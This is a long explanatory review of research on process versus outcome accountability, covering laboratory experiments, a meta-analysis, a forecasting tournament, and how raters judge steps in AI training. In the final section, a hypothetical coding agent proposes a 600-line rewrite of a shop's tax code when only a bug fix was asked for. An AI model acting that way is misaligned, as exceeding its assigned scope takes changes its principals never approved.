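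Pokharel and colleagues repeated part of the study with eight language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one condition, a model made its own prediction before choosing a household, and its priorities hardly changed. The human study did not test the effect of making one's own prediction. Its two groups differed in whether they saw the algorithm's predictions, which the models in this condition did not see. The result therefore may not show a difference between models and people, as Pokharel and colleagues concluded.

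Predictions moved people's choices in different directions. In the second task, Kube and colleagues scored choices from 0 (always favouring the more vulnerable household) to 10 (always favouring the one with the better predicted result). Without predictions, the average score was 4.10 among people who later turned out to favour results and 4.42 among those who turned out to favour need. With predictions, the averages were 6.83 and 2.67, respectively. The predictions seem to have helped people act on priorities that the descriptions alone had left unclear.

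Neither priority is a mistake, and Kube and colleagues do not say that one is better. A caseworker who favours results might choose either the household most likely to end up settled or the one whose prospects the place would improve most. If one household's risk of needing help again falls from 20% to 15% and another's from 80% to 50%, the first ends up better off but the second benefits six times as much. Kube and colleagues counted a choice as favouring results if it went to the household with the better predicted final position. They did not test separately for choosing the household with the largest improvement, because predictions given only as low, medium or high made that priority hard to distinguish from the other two.

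## Process and outcome accountability in laboratory experiments

People may decide differently when they know someone will evaluate the decision. A caseworker who has to explain to her supervisor why a household got a place in transitional housing may read the file more closely than one whose supervisor only counts how many households come back. The first caseworker is under process accountability and the second is under outcome accountability.

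In a typical experiment, researchers tell one group in advance that its members will have to explain their reasoning, in writing or in an interview, and tell the other group that only the accuracy or success of its decisions will count. Sluga's doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Hour of Judgment*, distinguishes two versions of the second condition. Some researchers make participants defend their results in a report. Others only score the results, often for a cash bonus, so the two groups also differ in whether they explain themselves to anyone.

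### An audience with unknown views

The first experiments tested whether accountability of any kind changes how people think. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people that they would have to justify their positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew their audience's views moved towards them, while those who did not wrote down more complex thoughts that weighed several sides of the issue. One interpretation is that people try to anticipate every objection when they can't tell which answer their audience will like.

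People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Tetlock found that accountability reduced this tendency only if people knew they would be accountable before they saw any evidence. People who learn afterwards that they must justify a decision tend to look for arguments that support it.

Most later experiments on process accountability use the favourable version, in which participants know from the start that they will have to explain themselves, and nobody tells them what a good explanation would be.

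### The early case for process accountability

Simonson and Staw (1992) studied people who had backed a failing course of action and had to decide how much more to put into it. Suppose a company has spent $6 million on a product, and another $2 million would finish it but bring in only $1 million. The company should stop, because the $6 million is gone either way and finishing would lose another $1 million. People often continue because of the money already spent, which economists call a sunk cost.

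Simonson and Staw found in an experiment that people under process accountability invested less in a failing course of action than people under outcome accountability, and suggested that process accountability could be a "potent deescalation technique". A plausible reason is that a manager who must answer for results wants to keep a failing project going in case it recovers, while one who must answer for her reasoning can defend closing it.

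The finding may not be reliable. Patil and colleagues (2014) listed it first among the benefits of process accountability, but Sluga notes that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2020) failed to replicate it.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) examined probability judgments, which can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. A person's judgments are well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if she gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better.

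An invented example shows how the two can diverge. Three people judge the same 100 job applicants, half of whom will succeed if hired.

| What the person says | What happens | Strength or weakness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everybody | 50 of 100 succeed | Calibrated, but does not discriminate | 0.25 |
| 90% for one half, 10% for the other | 35 of 50 succeed in the first half, 15 of 50 in the second | Discriminates, but is overconfident | 0.25 |
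| 70% for the same first half, 30% for the other | The same | Calibrated and discriminates | 0.21 |

Process accountability improved calibration in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's first experiment and discrimination in their second, but did not make judgments more accurate overall, according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017). The table shows how this is possible, since someone who moves from the first row to the second discriminates better but has the same score.

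Sluga summarises the experiments more favourably, saying that people under process accountability judged probabilities more accurately than people under outcome accountability. Both summaries can be right, because Hoffmann and colleagues are comparing process accountability with no accountability at all. If people under process accountability do better than people under outcome accountability but no better than people who are not accountable, the difference may arise because outcome accountability makes judgement worse.

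Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found that people who had to justify their process used irrelevant information more often. Irrelevant facts can weaken people's use of relevant ones, which is called the dilution effect, and Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found signs that accountability can make this worse. People who expect to explain a judgment may be reluctant to admit that they ignored some of the information they were given.

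Other early studies mostly favoured process accountability:

- Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) had people judge job interviews and compared their judgments with supervisors' ratings of how well the interviewees did their jobs. Process accountability made the judges more attentive.
- Doney and Armstrong (1996) surveyed people who buy for organisations. Those who reported more process accountability also reported more effort in gathering and analysing information. There was no such link for outcome accountability. This is only a correlation between people's own reports.
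- Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) found a disadvantage. Process accountability made people more susceptible to the decoy effect, in which an inferior third option changes the choice between the other two. If one applicant is slightly worse than Anna in every respect, Anna looks better, and the chooser has an easy reason to give for picking her over Ben.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why process accountability might help. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that answering for results causes harmful stress, because people cannot fully control results. Sluga knew of only one study that measured stress, by Häusser and colleagues (2017), and it found similar levels under the two kinds of accountability. The idea that people who must explain their process consider information more carefully has more support, although the evidence is mixed. Dalla Via and colleagues tracked participants'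 eye movements and found that they searched harder under process accountability, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information the two groups looked up.

### Cues that add up and cues that interact

If process accountability works by making people reason more carefully, it should help only where careful reasoning is the right approach. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) describes three studies that tested this with multiple-cue judgment, in which people estimate a quantity from several clues.

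Their participants played a marketing manager who had to predict the popularity of phones designed for elderly people. According to Sluga, who later reused the task, each phone was red or blue, large or small, and rectangular or curvy, and its keys formed a plus or a circle, making 16 possible phones. In the first part of the task, participants predicted a phone's popularity and then learned the true figure, which included some random error. They had to work out from this feedback what made a phone popular. In the last part they received no feedback.

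The process group knew that they would see one of the phones again and have to explain how its popularity could be determined, and that they would be evaluated on the quality of this explanation. The outcome group knew that they would be evaluated only on the accuracy of their predictions.

de Langhe and colleagues used two kinds of task. In an elemental task, each cue adds a fixed amount to the total. In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on another. An invented example with only two cues shows the difference.

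| Phone | Popularity if the cues add up | Popularity if the cues interact |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, large | 7 | 7 |
| Blue, small | 6 | 3 |
| Red, large | 4 | 3 |
| Red, small | 3 | 7 |

In the middle column, blue adds three points and a large size adds one. A person who learns these two facts can predict how popular any phone is, including one she has never seen. In the last column, blue and red phones are equally popular on average, and so are large and small ones. A person who studies one cue at a time will conclude that neither matters. To predict popularity, she has to notice how color and size combine or remember each phone.

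Psychologists describe two strategies for such tasks. In cue abstraction, people work out how much each cue matters, weight the cues accordingly and add them up. An estate agent does this when she values a house by its size, its garden and its distance from the station. In exemplar memory, people compare the new case with similar ones they remember, as the agent does when she thinks of a house she sold in the next street. Cue abstraction suits elemental tasks, and exemplar memory suits configural ones.

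de Langhe and colleagues argued that process accountability motivates people to analyse, which improves cue abstraction. Recalling similar cases is largely automatic, so the motivation should not affect it. Their results fitted this account. Participants under process accountability consistently made better judgments than those under outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but the advantage disappeared in the configural ones.

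In the second and third studies, the effect of process accountability depended on people's analytical intelligence and on how much they preferred to reason things through. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, participants who scored low on a scale of rational thinking applied cue abstraction more consistently when they were accountable for their process, which explained the gain in accuracy. Applying a method more consistently would not have helped if the method had been wrong.

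Patil and colleagues describe the result on configural tasks as an improvement under outcome accountability. The abstract of the original paper states only that the advantage of process accountability does not extend to these tasks, and Sluga describes accuracy in the two groups as very similar. The studies therefore show that process accountability stops helping on configural tasks, but not that outcome accountability is better there.

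Sluga repeated the elemental task with students from the same university pool, after one of the original researchers had checked the materials. He also used a new version in which two of the four cues were useless. Process accountability again seemed to improve accuracy and encourage analytical thinking, but the effects were about half as large as in the original studies and the statistical evidence was much weaker. In another experiment, with a different task, process and outcome accountability produced almost the same level of analytical thinking.

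Sluga also found some evidence that people under process accountability could say more accurately which cues mattered. However, their confidence was no better calibrated than that of the outcome group, unlike in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's study. He argues that the field had almost no independent replications, although researchers manipulate accountability in very different ways.

### Justifying judgments without improving them

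Hoffmann and colleagues asked whether having to justify judgments makes people switch to cue abstraction. If so, justification should improve judgments in elemental tasks and worsen them in configural ones. The study compared people who justified their judgments with people who did not. Neither group was explicitly held accountable for outcomes.

In their first experiment, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate how poisonous bugs in drawings were, from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre. The length of a bug's legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back predicted its toxicity. The researchers multiplied the four cues together, so the effect of each depended on the others. Participants made 250 judgments and saw the correct answer after each.

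One group had to justify 20 of the 250 judgments, without knowing in advance which ones. They had to explain their approach so that another person could arrive at the same estimate, and the closer that person came, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group stated how much each feature contributed to a bug's toxicity, which tested whether putting a judgment into words has an effect of its own. A third group only made the judgments. Afterwards, all three groups judged 15 new bugs without feedback.

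Justification did not reduce accuracy, either during training or with the new bugs. Hoffmann and colleagues reported Bayes factors of about 5.5 for both stages, meaning that the data were about 5.5 times as likely if the groups did not differ in accuracy as if they did. Most people in the group that only made judgments relied on memory of earlier bugs, and the other groups did not use different strategies.

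In the second experiment, 110 people in Basel judged bugs whose cues simply added up, so justification should have helped, but it did not. For the new bugs, the data were about 11 times as likely if justification had no benefit as if it improved accuracy.

The content of the justifications may explain this. Participants gave reasons in 70% of their justifications in the first experiment and 56% in the second. In the others, they often just described the bug. People who gave reasons more often, or gave better explanations, were not noticeably more accurate. Justifying a judgment mainly made people slightly less confident in it.

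Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability had an advantage in earlier experiments only because outcome accountability made people perform worse. This would explain why the advantage disappears when the comparison group is not accountable for anything. DeCaro and colleagues (2011) also found no benefit over an unaccountable group in a task that people could solve with a rule, and videotaping participants made them worse at one they could not solve that way.

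Another possible explanation is that twenty justifications in 250 judgments were too few to change how people worked. All participants also earned points for accuracy on every judgment, so even the comparison group had a reason to care about outcomes. Separating these explanations properly would require an experiment that compares process accountability, outcome accountability and no accountability on the same task with the same pay.

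### Pooling nine experiments

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined the experiments that directly compared the two kinds of accountability. They work in nursing and wanted to know which kind hospitals should use, but found no experiments with nurses. They found seven papers, which they treated as nine experiments with 1,080 participants.

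They expressed each result as a difference measured in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring process accountability. The pooled difference was −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.03, so on average neither kind was clearly better. They then divided the experiments by task complexity. Outcome accountability was better in the six complex tasks (−0.48, interval −0.62 to −0.33), and process accountability was better in the three simple ones (0.96, interval 0.72 to 1.20).

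Sharon and colleagues attribute this to people's limited attention. In a simple task, people under process accountability have enough attention to examine every piece of information, while people under outcome accountability fall back on familiar habits. In a complex task, examining everything is overwhelming, and focusing on the result saves effort.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the meta-analysis is weak evidence for it because the results varied widely between experiments. Sharon and colleagues report an I² of 96%, meaning that almost all the variation in the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. I² remained high when the experiments were divided by complexity, at 92% for complex tasks and 84% for simple ones.

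The intervals are also too narrow. The interval around −0.09 is about as wide as it would be if one experiment had tested all 1,080 people, so it does not account for differences between the experiments. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that accounting for them would increase the margin of error from 0.12 to about 0.6. The margin for the complex tasks would increase by a similar amount, and the apparent advantage of outcome accountability on those tasks would probably no longer be statistically significant.

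Treating the experiments this way also gives the most weight to the largest. Chang and colleagues' (2017) forecasting tournament supplied 422 participants, about half of the complex group if the stated total is right.

Sharon and colleagues had two reviewers with nursing expertise score each task on three aspects of complexity. The table shows the participants they list and the scores they gave.

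| Task | Participants (outcome; process) | Total complexity score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 207; 215 | 3 | High |
| Predicting the popularity of phones | 43; 44 | 3 | High |
| Computer decision simulation, first time | 44; 46 | 3 | High |
| Computer decision simulation, second time | 207; 215 | 2 | High |
| Predicting applicants' performance at abstract thinking | 39; 40 | 2 | High |
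| Negotiating a sales contract | 15; 15 | 2 | High |
| Predicting applicants' performance at orderly processes | 39; 40 | 1 | Low |
| Judging job interviews | 80; 0 | 1 | Low |
| Generating product ideas | 37; 36 | 0 | Low |

The second run of the computer simulation has the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament, which looks like a copying error. The entry for job interviews has nobody in the process group, so it could not have produced a comparison. The participants in the table add up to 1,362, not 1,080. These may be mistakes only in the table, but if they also affected the calculations, the pooled figures are wrong. The two runs of the simulation may not be independent if the same people took part in both.

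The labels "simple" and "complex" are also doubtful. Reviewers could score each aspect of a task from 0 to 3, and Sharon and colleagues say that a mean score of 2 or 3 counted as high complexity. No task scored more than 1 on any aspect, so by this rule all nine would be simple. The labels make sense only if the rule applied to the total score, and in that case the most complex "simple" task scored just one point below the simplest "complex" ones.

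Two examples suggest that something other than complexity may explain the pattern. The phone task counts as complex, but de Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability helped when its cues added up and made no difference when they interacted. Neither result favours outcome accountability. The two tasks about job applicants fall on opposite sides of the dividing line, although both come from Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017). Sluga summarises that paper as finding that outcome accountability works better when people must justify themselves against a specific standard that is wrong for the task. Such a standard can cause problems in simple tasks too.

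The selection leaves out much of the early evidence. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates did not publish the means and standard deviations needed for the calculation, and the reviewers excluded their paper after failing to reach them. The seven papers also do not include Simonson and Staw's experiment or the failed replication of it by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. Sharon and colleagues advise caution because the experiments were few, of moderate quality and mostly run on students.

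### What laboratory experiments leave out

Patil and colleagues doubt that managers could learn much from even a perfect summary of these experiments. Participants under process accountability usually don't know what their evaluators consider a good procedure, so they have to think of one that would satisfy any reasonable critic. Employees usually know exactly which procedure their employer expects, and they can satisfy the evaluator by following it, whether or not it suits the case.

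They also argue that the two kinds of accountability signal different attitudes toward participants. A person in the process group typically expects an interview about her thinking, which suggests that her views are interesting. A person in the outcome group often gets only a score and perhaps a bonus. Changing a few words can turn a friendly request to help the researchers understand her view into a demand to defend it. If people work better when they feel respected, respect may explain some of the advantage of process accountability.

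Sluga proposes testing this by collecting the instructions used in past experiments, asking new participants how respectful or controlling each one feels, and checking whether the ratings predict the size of the effects.

### Following rules and chasing results

Outside the laboratory, Patil and colleagues see a trade-off between control and innovation. Process accountability encourages people to follow established procedures, which make decisions more reliable and let an organisation use what it has already learned. But people may keep following these procedures after they become obsolete.

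Following the standard procedure is also the easiest choice to defend. If the result is bad, the employee can say that she followed the rules or had no choice. An evaluator who checks only whether she followed the rules has to accept this excuse, even when it is clear from the results that the rules were not working.

Process accountability may also hinder creative thinking. Eskenazi, whose experiments Sluga describes, found that it made people worse at remote associates problems, in which they look for a word that connects three others (such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake"). The comparison group was not accountable at all, so outcome accountability might have done the same harm. Sluga also reports preliminary evidence that people under outcome accountability adapt faster when the best strategy is to ignore some of the information. Such a strategy may be hard to justify to an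 evaluator who expects thoroughness.

Outcome accountability leaves people free to try new methods, but people held accountable for results beyond their control may cut corners or manipulate the measure, as teachers do when they find ways to adjust their pupils' test scores. A less obvious problem is that the organisation learns less. If nobody examines how a successful employee got her results, the organisation may be unable to repeat them and won't know which of its old procedures to replace.

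Luck in evaluations can sometimes improve performance. Sluga describes work by Kareev and Avrahami on competitions for a bonus, in which closer monitoring identified the better performers more accurately but could lower everybody's performance. With looser monitoring, a weaker competitor could win by luck, which gave her a reason to try and kept the stronger one from relaxing. Looser monitoring may therefore motivate people, but it does not make evaluations fairer.

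### Trust and distrust

The choice between process and outcome accountability also depends on how much managers trust their employees. Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) found that people who suspected employees of being opportunistic tended to prefer outcome accountability. They apparently thought it was harder to cheat, since a careful procedure seems easier to fake than a good result.

Patil and colleagues report that political views affected whom people distrusted. American liberals tended to want strict outcome accountability for companies' compliance with equal-opportunity laws, so companies would answer for how many minority employees they had, not how carefully they made hiring decisions. Conservatives tended to want it for public school teachers, who would answer for test scores, not lesson plans.

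Evidence of cheating did little to settle the disagreement. When told that teachers had manipulated test scores, liberals mostly blamed the pressure and wanted to switch to process accountability, while conservatives saw a reason for stricter outcome accountability. The two sides switched positions when told that corporate personnel managers had manipulated hiring numbers. These findings concern people's beliefs about accountability and are not evidence about which system works better.

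Employees can also read an accountability system as a sign of distrust. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which close monitoring made people less creative and less trustworthy. Process accountability can signal distrust as easily as outcome accountability can, if managers impose detailed procedures because they doubt employees would choose sensible ones.

As a remedy, Patil and colleagues propose giving employees more respect and influence under either system. Managers could explain whom a procedure protects (air traffic controllers, for example, know that their rules keep passengers safe) and give employees a fair hearing when they depart from it. They expect this to make people under process accountability pay attention to results, and people under outcome accountability pay attention to methods. They cite research on motivation and fairness in support but do not test the idea directly.

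Many organisations combine process and outcome accountability. A bank may limit the risks its investment managers can take and reward them for their returns within those limits. This can fail when the goals conflict. In research on teams whose members were rewarded both individually and collectively, people tended to concentrate on one goal at the expense of the other.

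## Process accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament

Laboratory experiments on accountability usually last a single session, and the experimenters know the right answers from the start. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability over ten months, using questions about future world events. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, and other people rated the explanations while the questions were still open.

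### The forecasters and their instructions

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting competition from 2011 to 2015, and the study took place in its last season. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave a probability, with a written justification if they wished, and could change their forecast until the question closed. Most were American men with university degrees, and 39% had taken part the year before.

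Everyone first took a 90-minute online course that taught them to check how often similar events had happened, adjust forecasts as news arrived, review past mistakes and consider which leaders and institutions could cause or block an event. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability, and to work alone or in teams of 13.

| Condition | What counted | Scores during the season | Alone | In teams |
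|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy, however they reached the forecast | Accuracy, whenever a question closed | 215 | 404 |
| Hybrid | Accuracy and process equally | Both | 212 | 410 |
| Process | The quality of their forecasting process | Process, once a month | 207 | 402 |

The researchers told the process group that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores. They expected process accountability to help at first and outcome accountability to do better later, after people had time for trial and error. Working in teams did not significantly change how the three conditions compared.

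### How the researchers scored a process

The process score ran from 0 to 100 and had two halves. The first measured behaviour. Chang and colleagues searched the three earlier seasons for habits that went with accurate forecasting and chose four:

- how many forecasts a person made on each question
- how many links they included in each justification
- how often they clicked on news stories on the forecasting site
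- how many justifications they marked as especially useful, which the researchers called key comments

The four measures counted equally, and the researchers rescaled the total so that the lowest scorer got 0 and the highest got 50. Team members were scored on four extra measures, such as how often they voted for a teammate's comment. Forecasters knew roughly how the score worked but not which habits it included, so they could not easily raise it, such as by clicking on links at random.

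The second half came from forecasters in a separate part of the tournament, who had learned the same guidelines and were not competing with the writers. About 11 of them read each key comment and rated it from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful") for how much it helped their own forecasting and how insightfully it applied the guidelines. They did not see the writer's name or probability. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters and put the averages on a scale from 0 to 50.

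Results had therefore already shaped this process standard. The researchers chose the habits because those habits had predicted accuracy, and earlier experiments had shown that the training improved forecasts. According to the feedback letter in the paper's appendix, the researchers withheld the raters' scores until they had validated them. Few employers have such good evidence for their procedures. If process accountability did badly here, arbitrary rules would be an unlikely explanation.

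The standard still had a weakness, because a habit that correlates with accuracy does not necessarily cause it. Someone who follows a story closely will probably update often and forecast well, but a forecaster who updates often because she suspects that it counts may not become more accurate.

### What the raters could know

The *Appendix* follows one comment on the question of whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria before March. On 5 November, Forecaster A put the chance at 15%, explaining that a no-fly zone would take hundreds of American aircraft and cost about $1 billion a month, and that there was no UN mandate for it. Six days later, Forecaster B, who had put the chance at 30%, read the comment, rated it 4 and lowered her own forecast to 15%. Nobody had announced a no-fly zone when the question closed at the end of February.

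Forecaster B rated the reasoning more than three months before the question closed. The other raters also seem to have rated comments on open questions, because they could revise their own forecasts afterward, which would make no sense once a question had closed. Chang and colleagues do not explicitly rule out ratings on closed questions, but the design makes them unlikely. Outcome bias and hindsight bias in the strict sense should therefore not have affected the ratings, although a rater who read a comment late might have seen news that its writer had not.

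Knowledge of the results could have affected the feedback to process forecasters in one way. During the first months, the researchers sent these forecasters examples of good comments instead of the raters' scores. They took the examples from questions that had closed in the past month, so whoever chose them could have known which forecasts had been right.

The raters had already forecast the same questions themselves, according to Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), who reanalysed the ratings in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. Hiding the writer's probability concealed little, since anybody who reads Forecaster A's comment can tell that A thought a no-fly zone unlikely. A rater could therefore have scored a comment higher because she agreed with its conclusion, and Chang and colleagues do not report a test of this.

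*Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) analysed 8,498 of the comments and provides indirect evidence about what the ratings reflect. Comments with higher ratings also led more readers to change their forecasts (r = 0.45). If raters had rewarded only agreement, they would have had little reason to change their forecasts after reading the comments they liked best. The ratings therefore probably reflect more than agreement, though agreement may still have played a part.

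### How accurate the groups were

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with a Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer to a question. It runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), so scores are twice as large as on the 0-to-1 version used for the job applicants earlier. Suppose somebody gives one of two answers a 75% chance and the other 25%. The score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if the first answer is right and 1.125 if it is wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

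For the main comparison, the researchers averaged all the forecasts in a condition for each day that a question was open, then scored the average. Over 135 questions, these pooled scores were 0.277 for outcome accountability, 0.297 for hybrid and 0.330 for process. A forecaster who is 83% sure of every yes-or-no answer, and is right 83% of the time, would average about 0.28, compared with about 0.33 if both figures were 79%. The gap between outcome and process accountability was small by convention (d = 0.23) but statistically clear.

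The gap between individuals was even smaller. Process forecasters scored 0.018 worse than outcome forecasters, a barely significant difference, and hybrid forecasters did about as well as outcome forecasters. Chang and colleagues do not explain why pooling widened the gap. Perhaps people who followed the same guidelines made similar mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel.

On the earliest questions, individuals under process and outcome accountability were almost equally accurate (an estimated gap of 0.001), but the outcome group was more accurate on later questions. The pooled forecasts also diverged, both over the season and between the first and last day of each question.

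On the Brier score, the gap between the pooled forecasts widened only modestly over the season. It widened more when measured by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, but that measure rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely gets the best expected score by forecasting 100%. Part of that widening could therefore mean that outcome forecasters became bolder rather than more accurate. This was also the only measure on which the pooled process forecasts had the early advantage the researchers had expected, and that advantage was tiny.

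### Why process forecasters fell behind

When people submitted a forecast, they could report which of the ten concepts from the course they had used. Those who reported more concepts were more accurate, by about the same amount in all three conditions, so the guidelines themselves do not seem to have been the problem. Yet process forecasters were less accurate than outcome forecasters who reported using the guidelines equally often.

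Chang and colleagues suggest that results contain lessons that guidelines leave out, and that people under outcome accountability were freer to learn them by trial and error. This explanation fits the way the gap grew, but they did not test it directly. The quality of the feedback could also explain the gap. Outcome forecasters received an accuracy score about three times a month, on questions they remembered answering. Process forecasters received one score a month and did not know what went into it, so they may have learned more slowly. They may also have spent time writing and polishing comments while outcome forecasters used that time to forecast.

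### Sharing what they knew

Process accountability did more to help other people, as measured by how often raters changed their forecasts after reading a comment. They did so 10.6% of the time when the writer was under process accountability, 9.9% under hybrid accountability and 8.2% under outcome accountability. Both differences from the outcome group were statistically significant. A plausible reason is that people who expect evaluators to read their reasoning write more of it down.

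The researchers also measured whether these changes made forecasts more accurate. When Forecaster B lowered her forecast on the no-fly zone from 30% to 15%, her Brier score improved from 0.18 to 0.045 because the event did not happen. Across all conditions, 85% of changes were improvements. The average improvement was similar whichever group the comment's writer belonged to, so the advantage of process comments came from persuading more people to change their forecasts. In 1,000 readings, process comments would prompt about 24 more changes than outcome comments, about 20 of which would be improvements.

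### Did the ratings track accuracy?

The ratings tracked accuracy, but weakly. People whose comments got higher ratings tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.27. Karvetski and colleagues examined 5,190 of the comments on yes-or-no questions and reached a similar conclusion with stricter rules about whom to include. A forecaster's average rating correlated at 0.40 with accuracy over the season, but the rating of a single comment correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast relative to other recent forecasts on the same question.

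Even perfect ratings of reasoning would correlate weakly with single results, because an event sensibly forecast at 10% still happens one time in ten. But a correlation of 0.07 is still low. In a separate analysis, Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the accuracy of their single forecasts in the next.

The researchers also had a language model score the same comments for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. A combined score correlated at 0.23 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.50 with that of forecasters. The comparison with human raters favors the model because it saw the writer's probability, which the raters did not, and because the researchers had fitted the combined score to predict accuracy, while the raters were judging usefulness and use of the guidelines. On a newer set of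 forecasts, people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the model did, but did not match it for forecasters.

Raters most visibly rewarded length. A comment's rating correlated at 0.62 with its length (the square root of its word count), although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of single forecasts. Comments from process forecasters scored 0.17 points higher on the five-point scale than those from outcome forecasters, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for length and for how many guidelines the writers reported using.

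Schwartz and colleagues checked whether highly rated comments led to better forecasts. Among the 4,317 comments that led at least one reader to change a forecast, a comment's rating had almost no correlation with whether the change was an improvement (r = 0.01). The measure of improvement is noisy because many comments prompted only one change. Comments that led to improvements tended to contain words such as "no" and "unlikely", perhaps only because most of the events in the questions never happened.

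### Limits of the comparison

The tournament cannot show whether process accountability is better than no accountability, which the laboratory experiments had also left unsettled. Chang and colleagues included a group without accountability, whose pooled score was 0.411, against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group on the same separate platform. They describe assignment to these two groups as random in their methods, but later write that people were not randomly assigned to the group without accountability. That group also received no training or feedback. Training probably mattered little, since outcome forecasters who skipped the course did as well as those who took it (0.269 against 0.277), but the missing feedback could explain much of the difference between the groups. The claim that outcome accountability improves accuracy about twice as much as process accountability is based on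 this comparison.

Chang and colleagues could test only one version of each regime. They acknowledge that different guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group, and that the hybrid group's equal weights were arbitrary. They also expect process accountability to work better where people need to coordinate, or where following the standard procedure reliably produces good results. Their forecasters had unusually good conditions for learning from outcomes, because each of the more than 130 questions had a clear answer within months.

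Dropout may also have affected the comparison. Among people working alone, 86% of outcome forecasters stayed to the end, compared with 78% of process forecasters, and the direction of any resulting bias is unknown. The published copy of the feedback letter for process forecasters also includes a statement that the researchers would judge them on the accuracy of their forecasts. This is probably a mistake, since the rest of the letter describes only process scores, but if the letter went out in that form, it blurred the difference between the groups.

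Forecasters held accountable for their process learned how each question they had forecast turned out, and they received their accuracy scores when the season ended. Those who remembered their forecasts could work out roughly how well they were doing and adjust their methods. A process group that never learned the results might have fallen further behind.

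## What step raters in AI training are asked to judge

In the forecasting tournament, raters scored how useful a comment was to them and how well its writer had applied the guidelines. AI developers ask step raters different questions, only some of which require a prediction.

### Validity, progress and approval

A step rater may have to answer one of three questions, or a mixture of them:

- Validity: is this step correct?
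- Progress: does it bring the task closer to success?
- Approval: would you want the agent to take it?

The coding agent's work on the invoices shows how they differ. Suppose the agent reports that the billing module has four rounding rules. If a rater opens the module and finds them, the report is correct, whether or not the shop ever gets its invoices right. She can check much of the proposal in the same way, including whether one function could replace the four rules.

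The rater cannot check whether the rewrite will bring the shop closer to correct invoices. That depends on whether the tax calculation still works afterward, so her answer changes with her estimate of the risk. It also depends on who does the remaining work, because an agent that writes the missing tests first may succeed at a rewrite that a careless agent would botch.

When raters decide whether to approve a step, they usually consider both how much progress they expect it to make and what they want. A rater may expect the rewrite to save time and still refuse it because the shop asked for a bug fix, not 600 changed lines. She could apply a fixed rule instead of forecasting, such as one that bars agents from changing tax code without permission, but then whoever wrote the rule has done the forecasting for her.

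*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) formalizes the same split for long processes such as factory lines and chains of reasoning. Each step has a validity label, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if not. Each point in the process also has a separate value, which is the probability of eventual success if the work continues in the same manner.

Emadi also notes a limit on judging steps one at a time. A proof step that looks irregular may be valid in context, and some components can be tested only after assembly. If the coding agent deletes a function that it plans to replace two steps later, a rater who sees only the deletion can't tell whether it is a mistake. She can judge validity without forecasting only if she can see everything the step depends on.

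### How people labelled mathematics

Mathematics looks like the easiest place to ask only about validity, but the two best-known sets of human labels both mix in some progress.

In their main text, Lightman and colleagues describe a positive label as meaning that a step is correct and reasonable. Under the instructions in their appendix, a positive step must be appropriate, reasonable and correct, contain only calculations that are easy to verify, and make progress towards the solution. A step that meets all of these conditions except the last is neutral, and any other step is negative. For example, one of their problems leads to the equation 5x = 6x − 14. Rewriting the right side as −14 + 6x should be neutral, because it is correct but does not help. Concluding that x is 14 should be positive.

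Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the final answers to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem.

Labellers could also infer something about the outcome from how the solutions were chosen. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because the model would learn the most from those. In the main phase, only 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. A labeller who noticed this would expect to find a mistake before reading a line. The expectation was usually right, but it could have made a doubtful step look worse. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems, which would catch a careless labeller but does not show what the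 labels would have been without the final answer.

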